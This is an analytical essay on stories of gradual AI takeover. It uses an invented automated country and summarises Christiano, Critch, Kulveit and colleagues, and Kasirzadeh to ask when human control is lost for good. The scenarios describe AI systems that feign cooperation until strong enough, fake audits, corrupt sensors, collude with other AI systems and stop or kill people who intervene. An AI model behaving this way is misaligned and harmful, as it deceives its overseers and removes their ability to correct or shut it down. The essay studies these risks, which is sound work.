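# When human influence is lost for good in AI catastrophe stories without a decisive turning point

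## Stories in which control is lost without a decisive event

In writing about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a gradual-failure story is a scenario in which people lose their influence over economies, states and cultures through many small steps, none of which decides the outcome alone. The more familiar AI catastrophe story depends on a decisive event with a clear date, such as a coup or an attack. Much of the recent debate about gradual failure starts from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that ordinary competitive adoption of AI could remove human influence for good. The paper identifies a 2002 taxonomy of existential risks by the philosopher Nick Bostrom as a forerunner.

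If human influence is lost for good, there is a time after which nobody can undo the loss. In a story made entirely of small steps, it isn't obvious when that time comes.

### An invented country

An imaginary country automates its state and its economy over fifteen years. In year 1 the tax office installs software that assesses returns, and refunds arrive in days instead of months. In year 3 the courts start to automate small claims, and later most civil cases, and the backlog disappears. Firms hand purchasing, lending and hiring over to software because those that keep people in these jobs lose customers to those that don't. By year 9 the treasury draws most of its revenue from the profits of automated companies and little from wages. The army automates supply, then patrols, then much of its command, and parents are glad that it no longer calls up their children. Voters approve of every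 step, and two governments win elections by promising to go faster.

In year 15 parliament votes to move a third of the country's electricity from data centres back to homes and farms, but the order has no effect that year or later. Nobody rebels, but the software that runs the grid gives its existing contracts priority over the order, and the automated courts uphold the contracts. The tax office cannot fine anyone without a court judgment. The army has no unit that could occupy a power station and no officer who would know how to run one. Ministers keep their offices and salaries, and the shops are full.

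In which year did the country lose control?

Year 15, though the natural answer, is a poor one because whatever made the order useless was already in place before the vote. A better answer needs a few more facts about this invented country. Suppose the only remedy was a reserve of officials, judges and engineers who could run the essential offices by hand. Training the reserve took six years, and only people who had once done the work could teach it. The last of them retired at the end of year 12. Parliament debated the reserve in year 6 and rejected it as a waste of money.

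In this case, year 6 was the last time action would have worked, because a programme begun later could not have finished before the teachers left. The loss became permanent at the end of year 12, when nobody remained who could carry out an order if the software did not, and people noticed the loss in year 15.

The country governed itself in the ordinary sense for six years after it had missed its only chance to go on doing so. In year 8, for example, parliament raised the fuel tax and the tax went up, because officials could still overrule the software. In years 13 and 14, parliament passed laws that happened to match what the automated offices would have done anyway. Its orders no longer mattered by then, but nobody had a reason to suspect this because everything it ordered still happened.

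The offices match three ways in which Kulveit and colleagues say states still depend on their citizens, namely tax revenue, the security forces and the legal system. The last scene has a precedent in Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), where military leaders with nominal authority issue an order and find that nothing obeys it.

But the case is contrived. A real parliament would not know that training takes six years, or that no other remedy exists. Each year of delay might have worsened the odds only a little, in which case "year 6" would be only a convenient label. The case also assumes that every step is popular, which is contested. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios as a class leave out opposition. He argues that feedback in them only ever makes matters worse, while real societies argue about new technologies, organise against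 them and sometimes reverse course. If he is right, a real version of the country would have had strikes, lawsuits and bitter elections, and so more events that a historian could date.

### What the country lost

The citizens in year 15 are comfortable, and their parliament is still formally sovereign. But they no longer have human influence, meaning people's collective ability to change what economies, states and cultures do. Kulveit and colleagues similarly describe disempowered people as unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, and they stress that living standards could rise for a while as this happens.

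In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticize the literature on losing control for seldom defining control. By their definition, someone is in control if they can set attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion and can reliably achieve them. The condition about foregone conclusions settles the puzzle of years 13 and 14. Parliament set goals in those years and all of them were met, but they would have been met without Parliament, so by this definition it was not in control.

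According to the same work, control depends on who holds it and at what level, and people can lose it without any AI gaining it. Both points apply to the invented country. In year 14, a farmer there still decided what to plant, but farmers as voters could no longer decide who got the electricity. No machine aimed to take control, and the grid software carried out its contracts.

Some losses of agency to a computer fall outside this category. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, examines situational disempowerment, which affects the individual user. It distinguishes this from gradual disempowerment, which is more permanent and structural, but suggests that a large amount of situational disempowerment could contribute to the gradual kind.

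A prosperous, peaceful country can still count as a catastrophe in the technical sense of the word. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, defines a catastrophic risk by the scale of the harm, for instance several million deaths, and an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. An existential catastrophe is therefore an event or process that does destroy that potential. Extinction qualifies, and so does a future in which people live on but can never again direct its course. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists permanent disempowerment as a separate endpoint from extinction and irreversible collapse. The term applies only if humanity has lost both its influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it. Handing decisions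 to machines does not meet that condition while people keep the right to take those decisions back and have something to replace the machines with.

By this standard the invented country has not suffered an existential catastrophe, because its neighbours could still send engineers. Writers on AI risk worry about gradual-failure stories in which the neighbours have done the same thing. If the loss of control is not permanent, the country is badly run but still well supplied.

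### Scenarios, with and without a turning point

A scenario describes one way events could unfold. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2009) traces the use of scenarios in planning to Herman Kahn and his associates at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the 1950s. Kahn wrote out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, and so persuaded the US Air Force that different sequences of events could end very differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which relies heavily on scenarios, calls them plausible descriptions built on a consistent set of assumptions, and its *Workshop on the Use of Scenarios in the Sixth Assessment Report* (2023) adds that they are neither predictions nor forecasts. An author can therefore publish a scenario while thinking it improbable. Christiano, for example, writes of his own scenario that any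 precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be very unlikely.

Takeover stories fit Kahn's format easily because there is a moment before the takeover and a moment after it. A well-known recent example is *AI 2027*, by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo in September 2025, describes it as a fast path to superintelligence that could end in a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those people intended.

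Chin compares sudden and gradual loss of control and gives a historical parallel for each. For sudden loss, he chooses the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973, in which the army overthrew an elected government whose party had gained votes six months before. He describes gradual loss as unintended, involving many agents instead of one and having no single defining event. His parallel is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share indices fell and recovered within half an hour, temporarily erasing almost $1 trillion of market value.

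The second parallel, the Flash Crash, resembles a gradual failure in that the automated trading that made it possible spread over years, although the crash itself has a date as exact as the coup's. In some gradual-failure stories, too, a late shock brings down a system that earlier damage has already weakened. We can date the collapse by this triggering event, but not the point at which the system became so fragile that one shock or another would have brought it down. The parallel is also weak because the market recovered the same afternoon, while the stories are about permanent losses.

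### "Gradual" need not mean slow

"Gradual" here means that there is no decisive event. The loss of control can still be fast, and several writers have only a few years in mind. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the process is gradual only by comparison with an overnight takeover. He cites Benjamin Todd, who suggested in a summary of Kulveit and colleagues' argument that it might take five to ten years. Mowshowitz thinks the point after which nothing helps could come sooner. Andrew Critch, in a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede the Earth to AI and die out as a result, and placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. Bostrom, by contrast, thought in 2002 that such an ending might take a relatively long time, and that near-term choices could still determine whether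 it happened.

These personal judgements are better evidence of what the writers mean by "gradual" than of what will happen. But they do rule out the inference that a process leaves plenty of time to reverse it just because it has no turning point. The invented country's fifteen years are on the long side.

### Who needs the date

The missing date makes a scenario harder to construct. In *The Use of Scenarios*, available on the Hudson Institute's website, Kahn says that a scenario gives the analyst a feeling for events and for the branching points that depend on critical choices. The analyst can then return to a branching point and follow the other branch. In a gradual-failure story every choice looks minor, so it is unclear where to return. The vote in year 15 makes a good last scene, but it shows people discovering that they have already lost control. A reader who mistakes it for the moment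 of loss will look for remedies in the wrong decade.

In practice, a forecast of when control will be lost depends on which event the question means. If somebody had asked at the start whether the country would lose control within ten years, a forecaster who foresaw every event correctly would have to answer yes if the question meant the last chance to act, and no if it meant either the permanent loss or its discovery. Real forecasts can also place such events years apart. Mowshowitz quotes the researcher known as Davidad, who put an irrecoverable loss of control one to five years away and human extinction ten to twenty. If such a forecaster gave a single "date of the AI catastrophe", it would be ambiguous unless he said which event he meant. Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* recommends asking about the point of no return, the day when those trying to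 prevent the outcome can no longer do much about it.

A government would want to know that date, but is less likely to notice it than any other. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over armed forces may decrease so subtly that nobody detects the change before people have ceded their authority. In the invented country, a government that waited for clear evidence would have acted nine years late. But acting early meant paying for the reserve of officials in year 6, when the automated offices were working very well and a minister would have had no evidence that the reserve was needed. Kulveit and colleagues concede that limits on AI will often mean giving up real benefits, and that the larger the sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to get around the limits. They list the location of the critical thresholds among the open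 research questions.

The invented country raises three questions about every story of this kind. The first is where authors place the loss of human influence, and how they end a story that has no coup or war to end it. The second is whether that point corresponds to anything in the world. The invented country has a boundary at Year 6 because its inventor put one there. An actual society might have a boundary like that, or it might only face odds that get a little worse every year. The third is whether a forecaster or a government can make any use of a boundary that nobody can observe.

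## How the stories mark the loss of control, and how they end

*AI 2027*, the takeover scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, explicitly splits into two endings. In late 2027, a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using an advanced AI system that researchers suspect is misaligned. In one ending, the committee keeps using it and AI later kills almost everyone. In the other, the committee slows down and people stay in charge.

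A reader who asks when the loss became permanent can start with that decision. The fork's position is only a storytelling choice, and a reader could object that earlier decisions mattered more, but would at least have two written futures to compare. Gradual-failure stories have no such fork. They still have to show people going from being able to change course to being unable to, and they have to stop somewhere. The best-known ones end in comfortable dependence, a late shock, an order that nobody obeys, a narrator looking back, or extinction, and one has no ending.

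### Comfortable dependence

Christiano's *What failure looks like* has two parts, each describing a problem he expected if nobody solved intent alignment, the task of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. Part I is about goals that are easy to measure. Machine learning works by trying many things and doing more of whatever succeeds, so it works best where success can be measured quickly. It will reduce reported crime more easily than actual crime, and increase people's wealth on paper more easily than their real control over resources. As people delegate more to such systems, the measurements stop reflecting what they were meant to track. Police forces keep complaints down by suppressing them. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

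For a while, people notice these failures and improve the measures. Then the repairs become too complex for human reasoning, so people automate them too, and the automated repairs also optimize for something measurable. Christiano marks the end of recovery by writing that large-scale attempts to fix the problem eventually run into the combined opposition of millions of systems pursuing simple goals. "Eventually" is his only indication of when this happens. He doesn't describe any of these attempts or identify the last one that could have worked.

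Christiano also writes in Part I that "there may not be any discrete point where consensus recognizes" the failure. This is a claim about recognition, though it is easy to misread as one about timing. It could be true even if control ended on a particular day, as long as people kept disagreeing about whether it had. He gives good reasons to expect disagreement, because people really do get richer for a while and the forces at work resemble ordinary corporate lobbying. He says less about why people who did agree would still fail. He argues that a state that put on the brakes would fall behind economically and militarily, but that is a problem for one state acting alone.

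Part I ends after humans have spread through the stars, where our current values are one force among many and not a strong one. The story shows that the loss lasts by skipping ahead to a time when nobody has regained control, but Christiano leaves open whether regaining it was impossible or people just failed. In a later comment, which a reader quotes below the post, he says he thinks misaligned AI that seeks power is the main thing that makes the problem permanent. If so, comfortable dependence would be a stage on the way to something worse.

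Mowshowitz asked in the comments whether Part I described a future catastrophe or current events. It is hard to tell from the plot, because officials already manipulate crime figures and companies already capture their regulators. Societies still sometimes reform both, so something beyond the behaviour Part I describes must make the future version permanent.

### A late shock

Part II is about systems that seek influence. Training keeps whichever systems score well, and a system that seeks influence has reason to score well because doing so gets it more responsibility. Such systems therefore start out useful and look harmless. Occasionally one fails in public, as when an automated company runs off with the money or a law-enforcement system seizes resources to keep people from shutting it down. Christiano adds that if people eliminate the small failures, there may never be a medium-sized one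 that alarms them enough to prompt a bigger response.

The point of no return comes when society could no longer recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems go wrong together. People may not notice when this happens. Until then, the systems do best by cooperating with existing institutions, but afterwards they do better by controlling whatever is left after a catastrophe. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack disrupts a few systems, their failures push others into conditions their training did not cover, and the collapse spreads. It leaves behind powerful influence-seeking systems that people probably cannot get rid of.

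The collapse can be dated to the shock. Christiano expects society to lose its ability to recover at about the same time, because a war makes a failure more likely and recovery harder. Oddly, this implies that if the war ended without a collapse, the society might regain its strength and be able to survive a failure in June that it could not have survived in March.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo later returned to the post and found this part too vague to use because it did not distinguish between recoverable and irrecoverable shocks. He asked whether AI would have to control the armed forces or only basic infrastructure, and how well the systems would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time. He now considered the scenario less likely than before. In an earlier comment, he had asked why the systems with the most influence would want a catastrophe at all, since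 they would have the most to lose. He pointed out that the world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, but that this does not make such coups likely.

Another commenter, Wei Dai, answered that the systems might expect to gain influence faster through a catastrophe, or might fear that people would otherwise take their influence back. His example was China's warlord era, when many military commanders became warlords without much coordination. The example supports the claim that many actors can defect together, but it gives less support to the claim that the loss of human influence would be permanent, because the warlord era ended.

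The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives the shock an even larger role, although she set out to describe a catastrophe with no decisive moment. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues against the philosopher Toby Ord's view that an existential catastrophe must by its nature be the decisive moment of human history. She calls this view the decisive hypothesis and proposes an accumulative hypothesis beside it, in which AI causes a series of smaller disruptions that together wear down society's resilience, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which society cannot recover. She compares the disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but significant in total.

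The definition of an accumulative catastrophe includes a triggering event, so every such catastrophe has a moment that looks decisive and that a historian could easily date. The two hypotheses differ in how much the event's effect depends on earlier damage. To tell them apart, one could ask whether the same shock would have destroyed a healthy society, as a decisive event would, or only one that was already weak.

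Kasirzadeh's illustration makes it hard to tell when human influence is lost for good. She calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", after its ingredients: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. It is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American-led and a Chinese-led bloc. Then an AI-driven cyberattack, which Kasirzadeh calls "the tipping point", hits critical power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose power, markets crash, riots follow, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

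In her introduction, a modest disturbance is enough to start the collapse once society is fragile, but simultaneous blackouts on three continents are not modest and would be a disaster even in a healthy world. The earlier damage does hinder recovery, because years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate on repairs and governments too busy at home to help each other. A reader can only guess how much of the collapse is due to the earlier damage and how much to the attack.

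To identify when control is lost, we would need to know the level of damage at which a society can no longer survive a shock. Kasirzadeh refers to critical thresholds throughout, and she draws the accumulating risk as a jagged line with partial recoveries on the way up. But in a footnote she lists what setting a threshold would take (risk assessment, historical precedent, expert consensus and continual monitoring) and says that evaluating thresholds is beyond the paper's scope. That limit is reasonable for a paper that introduces a concept, but it leaves the cyberattack as the only event in the story with a date.

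The last lines are more cautious than the definition. In them, recovery is extremely challenging and irreversible collapse is a real possibility. To the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ruining humanity's prospects, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. Interconnection is a good reason to think that a collapse would spread, but not that it would last, and most of the pandemic's disruption to trade and daily life was temporary.

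### An order that nobody obeys

Christiano gives Part II a second ending, in which the world avoids an open catastrophe long enough for armies, police forces and bureaucracies to become highly automated. Control over them then depends on a complicated system with many parts. One day military leaders issue an order and nothing happens. They panic and respond forcefully, but the response may run into the same problem, and "at that point the game may be up".

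An unwelcome order is a good test of control, like the invented country's vote in year 15. But governments have survived soldiers ignoring orders before. The forceful response matters more because it is an attempt to regain control. No other story describes such an attempt failing as plainly, though Christiano says only that it may fail.

The scene shows only when people discover that they have lost control. It does not explain why they have no options left after the first two attempts, when they might still cut the power, recruit soldiers or ask an ally for help.

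In the comments, Kokotajlo thought that Part II mapped fairly well onto an older Bostrom story in which an AI prepares in secret, cooperates until it is strong enough, then stops cooperating and takes over. If he is right, the losing side would experience the ignored order as a decisive event. The leaders learn of the takeover late because it required no fighting.

### Who controls the weapons

The researcher Carl Shulman thought Christiano's wording concealed where both parts were heading. He wrote that readers would conclude that no robot armies seize the world in these scenarios. As he understood them, every effective army would by then be robotic, and AI systems in conflict with people would have military force that even a united humanity could not overcome. As evidence of this misreading, he cited an article on the news site Vox by Dylan Matthews, who had described Part I as a story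 of human irrelevance and had taken the "influence" that AI systems seek to mean social influence, the kind a start-up needs with its investors.

Christiano agreed that the article was mistaken. He had meant control of the military as a central example of "influence", and he accepted that the word gave people the wrong idea. But he did not want to focus on the robot army. He thought things would go wrong before any such army could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than by losing a clean war. He admitted that stressing this could also mislead readers, since unity and stability might then look like a solution when they would only delay the problem. He thought stressing the robot army would be similarly misleading, because people would be in trouble with or without a literal army.

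Shulman replied that AI would end up controlling the means of coercion either way. He thought readers needed to understand both how the world gets onto the bad path and where that path leads, and he suspected that Christiano's attention to how it begins had interfered with conveying where it ends. Christiano conceded that there had been a miscommunication about the end state, and that his phrase for the outcome of Part II, "lots of obvious destruction", was an understatement. He still thought the ignored order was an accurate description.

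He conceded more about Part I. He did not expect robot armies at the time humans lose control, since developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people, and the video from the cameras would still look fine. But he did expect a robot takeover afterwards, perhaps within about a year. He therefore considered Part I misleading, because it described "the last moments where we could have actually done something", and those moments might seem brief to an onlooker. He wrote that if there is a Dyson sphere (a vast structure that collects a star's energy) in 2050, it isn't clear that anyone cares what happened in 2048 and 2049. He thought the most misleading part was the closing sentence, which describes an unhurried spread through the stars.

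He also defended his choice of period, arguing that by the time robots are killing everyone it is far too late, and that a sensible person would blame the earlier point at which everything got out of control. He worried, too, that the image of killer robots leads people to underestimate the problem, because it suggests that a machine that kills nobody must be safe.

Christiano and Shulman agree that people lose control before the armies matter, so Christiano wrote about the right period for dating the last chance. But Shulman's end state better explains why people could not simply change their minds, because it includes an army that nobody can defeat. The comfortable version of Part I has no such explanation, since prosperity would not stop people from changing course. Shulman also doubted that a partial loss of control could last long, which bears on whether people could recover from it.

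### Experts looking back

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) ends by looking back on events. Outer alignment is the problem of giving an AI system a training goal that matches what people want. In the story, this problem is harder than Christiano expects and society copes better than he expects, but the outcome is still worse than he expects. He places the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each count, so it was not his central forecast.

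AI systems run factories, design weapons and manage investments, and soon people can judge them only by results. In early failures, a financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report fake revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the drones can corrupt the messages coming out of it. People fix each problem by adding cameras, audits and penalties. When drones start to do harm that nobody can trace to an owner, new rules make the attacks traceable, although people don't understand how the rules work. Everyone is healthier, better educated and safer than before.

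The narrator announces the loss more than once. Fairly early, the narrator compares people to passengers on a train that is moving too fast to jump off. A few lines later, though, people could still shut everything down and let the factories sit idle while experts investigated. The United States could not do this alone without accepting military irrelevance, but it could do it together with China. Later, people are "resigned" to staying on the train, and later again the narrator says "now everything is totally out of our hands". Between these remarks, no treaty fails and nobody seizes anything, but the economy becomes harder to understand.

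Christiano's treatment of warnings is more informative, because it shows how recovery could become impossible without anybody preventing it. For a time watchdogs can explain why some development is dangerous, and this leads to real changes. Eventually true warnings are still given, but people can no longer tell them from false ones. Some automated auditors always report that there is no problem, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem that they can't demonstrate in a way people would understand.

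It also answers the obvious objection that, with so many competing AI systems, one of them should profit by exposing the others. In the story, one could try, but nobody could check the accusation. That is plausible when the plot is hidden in the design of a billion machines, but less plausible when the plot is simple. If it involved a single disconnected camera, for example, an AI auditor could show the camera to an engineer with little explanation.

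In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says the world might become hard to follow because AI systems would be very numerous, think very fast and know their own fields far better than any person. He adds that people who apply AI to a new field now often have to understand the field first, but that this work is likely to be automated too.

The story describes the catastrophe in one paragraph. Machines corrupt the sensors, seize the data centres, replace the training data with images of good news for ever, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. By now, people are either dead or totally disempowered. The narrator then reports that experts are not surprised: "It's not like there was a sudden event that we could have avoided".

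Taken literally, this is odd, since the seizure of the data centres was sudden. Christiano seems to mean that no last-minute discovery would have helped, because people could build better sensors only through slow human insight. The ending is useful because it makes clear that the cause lies far back and that a better-informed government in the final week would still have lost. But the only support for this is the word of experts who know how things turned out, and research on hindsight gives reason to be wary of such people. It is also unclear who these experts are if everyone is dead or powerless, so the closing judgement is really Christiano's own.

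Christiano's notes after the story further weaken the experts' verdict that nothing could have been done. He centred the plot on about three years between a slightly strange world and runaway technological change, which felt a bit fast to him. His own guess was three to thirty years, and he thought a much slower version would be significantly less frightening, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems. So the verdict holds for the fast version, but perhaps not for a thirty-year one.

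### Extinction

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) has the most final ending of these stories. "Multipolar" means that many AI systems and organisations hold power instead of one. Companies adopt software that can do managers' work, and those that don't lose ground. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with each other in mining, construction, power and manufacturing, until they form what Critch calls a production web, which needs nothing from other companies. Human employees leave with generous retirement packages. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so nobody can show in court that consumers have been harmed. Even the companies' directors can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it.

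Then people realise "with collective certainty" that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then the facilities are so widespread, well defended and bound up with basic needs that people cannot stop them. Arable land, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out, and humans die.

Extinction shows that the loss of control is permanent, but reveals little about when it occurred, except that it came before the last death. In the forecast that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch separated the two events, with the last humans dying between 2040 and 2050, in the decade after the handover of control. The story has a similar gap between the realisation and the end. This gap needs explaining, because people who can no longer breathe properly have lost the comforts that once made them reluctant to act. The only explanation given is that the facilities are well defended.

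One version of the story describes the last chance in more detail. Some people ask their governments to shut the production web down, but the governments find no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them, so they leave it running. A civil war is terrible, but governments have fought them over less than the survival of the species. Shutdown was perhaps still possible at that point, but the governments decided it wasn't worth a civil war. This is the closest any of the gradual stories comes to the fork in *AI 2027*, though Critch does not write the branch in which the governments shut the web down.

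Critch tells the production web story three times, and every version ends in extinction. In the first, companies automate managers before engineers, and in the second they start with the engineers. In the third, the banks automate themselves, whereas earlier the companies had abandoned them. Critch compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them is distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. He doesn't care much about where the story forks because competitive pressure keeps the companies on course, and if one firm or committee declines to take a step, another will take it.

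If that is correct, a story with a single decisive vote is misleading, since the vote would only change who did what. Critch argues for the absence of a decisive event, while the other writers mostly assert it. But the three versions are weak support for it, because the same person wrote all three endings. They differ in who automates first but hardly at all in how people resist. In the third, countries with strict rules either loosen them or decline in importance. A version in which several large countries kept strict rules together would have tested the idea better.

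### No last scene

Kulveit and colleagues describe outcomes rather than telling a story in the ordinary sense. For each of the economy, culture and the state, they describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, and a worse one, absolute disempowerment.

In the milder outcome people are well off. Human labour's share of income falls towards zero, but people may still live on investments or state payments. Nearly all economic activity comes to serve AI systems' operations. Human culture flourishes at the margins, and its position is compared to that of Indigenous cultures in North America, whose art now reaches a wider public than before but which have little weight in the states around them. Elections continue, and politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

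In the worse outcome, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some necessities disappear from the market while entertainment becomes almost free. Individuals become resources in cultural battles they can't follow. The state treats human input as a source of error or a security risk. Kulveit and colleagues compare people's economic position to that of cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

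They write nearly all of this with "might" and "could", and no scene shows anyone moving from the first condition to the second. They call the worse outcome for the state a "final state" but don't describe how it becomes final. The only trajectory they draw is for wages, which rise as automation spreads and then collapse before it is complete. This simplified model shows when people would lose their pay, which could be years before or after they lost their influence.

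Because the endings include no invented events, such as a cyberattack, readers have none to mistake for a forecast, and they can compare each description with the real world one item at a time. The form also makes clear that the paper counts the comfortable outcome as a catastrophe in its own right. But the descriptions can't show why a society that reached this outcome would be unable to leave it. The paper argues separately that the loss would be effectively irreversible, chiefly because institutions would no longer need people.

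### The endings compared

| Story | What marks the end of recovery | Last scene | Type of ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like*, Part I | Millions of systems oppose every large repair | Humans among the stars, with little influence | Comfortable dependence |
| *What failure looks like*, Part II | Society could not survive a correlated failure | A cascade of failures, or leaders whose response fails | Late shock, or ignored order |
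| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | People cannot tell true warnings from false ones | Experts say that no sudden event was avoidable | Narrator looking back |
| Critch's production web | People are certain of the danger and cannot stop the companies | Land, water and oxygen run out | Extinction |
| Kulveit and colleagues | None | None | No ending |
| Kasirzadeh's perfect storm | A cyberattack on three continents | War and global dysfunction | Late shock |

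Force appears in almost all of these stories, including the peaceful ones. The companies in the production web defend their factories. The machines in Christiano's 2021 story stop or kill people who interfere, and Christiano told Shulman to expect a robot takeover soon after the events of Part I. Kulveit and colleagues describe automated security services that can prevent a protest long before it would start. Kasirzadeh's story is the exception, because its ending depends on a general collapse.

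Although these stories leave out the coup, in most of them people still face something they could not defeat if they tried. A society could lose its influence over the economy and culture while its soldiers and police were still human and still willing to obey a parliament. None of these stories shows whether such a society recovers.

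## Why turning points are easier to name afterwards

When parliament in the invented country rejected a reserve of trained officials in year 6, a newspaper could have reported the vote, but not that parliament had just missed its last chance to keep control, because that depended on the next six years. If an engineer had found a way in year 10 to train the same people in twelve months, a later parliament could have corrected the mistake, and the same vote in year 6 would not have been the last chance.

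The philosopher Arthur Danto used the term "narrative sentences" for sentences that describe an event by referring to a later one. His best-known example is "The Thirty Years' War began in 1618". People in 1618 could see that fighting had started, but nobody could report that a thirty years' war had begun, because the war went on until 1648. *What did Danto show?* explains that Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows about every event as it happens and writes a complete record. The record for 1618 would still lack this sentence, because the sentence depends on events that had not yet happened.

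"This was the point of no return" is also a narrative sentence, because it describes one moment by saying that nobody could undo the loss at any later moment. It is harder to confirm than Danto's example. The length of the war has been settled since it ended in 1648, but a claim that people can never regain their influence stays open as long as there are people who might regain it. Extinction is therefore the only ending in the gradual-failure stories that would settle the claim. In the other endings, a historian writing a century after the loss could say only that nobody had regained that influence yet.

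### Waiting for the new course to last

The sociologist Andrew Abbott makes a related argument in *On the Concept of Turning Point* (1997). A turning point connects two stable periods that run in different directions, such as years of steady work and years of unemployment. Someone who has seen only the first period and one bad month can't tell whether that month is a turning point. *Conceptualizing Turning Points in Socio-economic Trajectories* (Legewie and Tucci, 2019) reports Abbott's conclusion that people can identify a turning point only after enough time has passed to show that a new course has begun.

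Abbott also makes this argument formally. If we plot a quantity over time, its turning points are the curve's maxima and minima. A point is a peak only if the curve falls afterwards, so the data up to that day can't show that it is one. Abbott remarks that an algorithm that could find turning points from past and present prices alone could beat the stock market.

This explains why people so often announce turning points that aren't there. The blog post *Turning points* (2008) gives the example of Nguyen Van Thieu, who took office in South Vietnam in 1967 amid talk of a new era, but the old policies and the slide towards a Communist victory continued.

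Legewie and Tucci object that a maximum may belong to a regular cycle, and that some profound changes, such as a change of occupation, don't appear as a maximum or minimum at all. The second objection is serious for gradual-failure stories. Suppose a country has 2,000 people who could run its offices by hand, loses 100 of them a year and needs at least 800. It falls short in the thirteenth year, but the graph of the decline is a straight line, so a historian looking for a change of direction would not find one. A point of no return therefore need not be a turning point in Abbott's sense, and waiting to see whether the decline lasts would not reveal the year in which it became irreversible.

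Danto's argument leaves open how well contemporaries can judge in practice which events will matter later. Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting history*, tested this on almost two million cables that the US State Department stored between 1973 and 1979. They scored each cable by how important its writers seemed to think it was, using signs such as its classification and whether it was meant for senior officials. They then compared the scores with which cables government historians chose, decades later, for the official record of American foreign policy, a selection of 1,723.

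The diplomats' judgement had some predictive value. Of the ten cables with the highest scores, eight concerned the most important events of the period, such as the Iranian Revolution. But across the whole collection, the highest-scoring cables were only four percentage points more likely to enter the official record than the lowest-scoring ones. A machine-learning model that also used the text did better on the cables from 1979, with 27 correct picks and 173 false alarms, compared with 17 correct picks and 753 false alarms for the diplomats' score. Risi and colleagues call their first set of results "mixed support" for Danto.

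Inclusion in an official record measures an event's importance, and an important event may not change what happens later. Still, the diplomats had the easier task, because a revolution is hard to miss, whereas gradual-failure stories consist of events like a tax office buying software, which would probably have received a very low score.

### Knowing how it ended

Once people know how events turned out, they tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in experiments published in 1975 and reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). Students in Israel read short descriptions of real events or clinical cases that they were unlikely to know. One, about a British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, described the Gurkas as few but brave and the British commanders as used to fighting on plains.

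One group read only the description and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same description plus a final sentence saying which outcome had occurred. The sentence gave each group a different outcome, so three of the four read a false one.

Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Students who read that the Gurkas had won, which didn't happen, gave that outcome 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who read no ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one the outcome seemed more likely to students who read that it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

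The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact 5.78 out of 7 on average, while those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it 4.11.

Telling people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who didn't know it. In a third, he asked students to guess what uninformed students had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points.

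Fischhoff acknowledges that it could be reasonable to raise an estimate after learning the outcome, since the outcome is evidence about how strong the two armies were. But that doesn't explain why students thought they would have given the higher estimate even without knowing the outcome. This mistake matters more for judging past governments, because it makes a reasonable decision look negligent.

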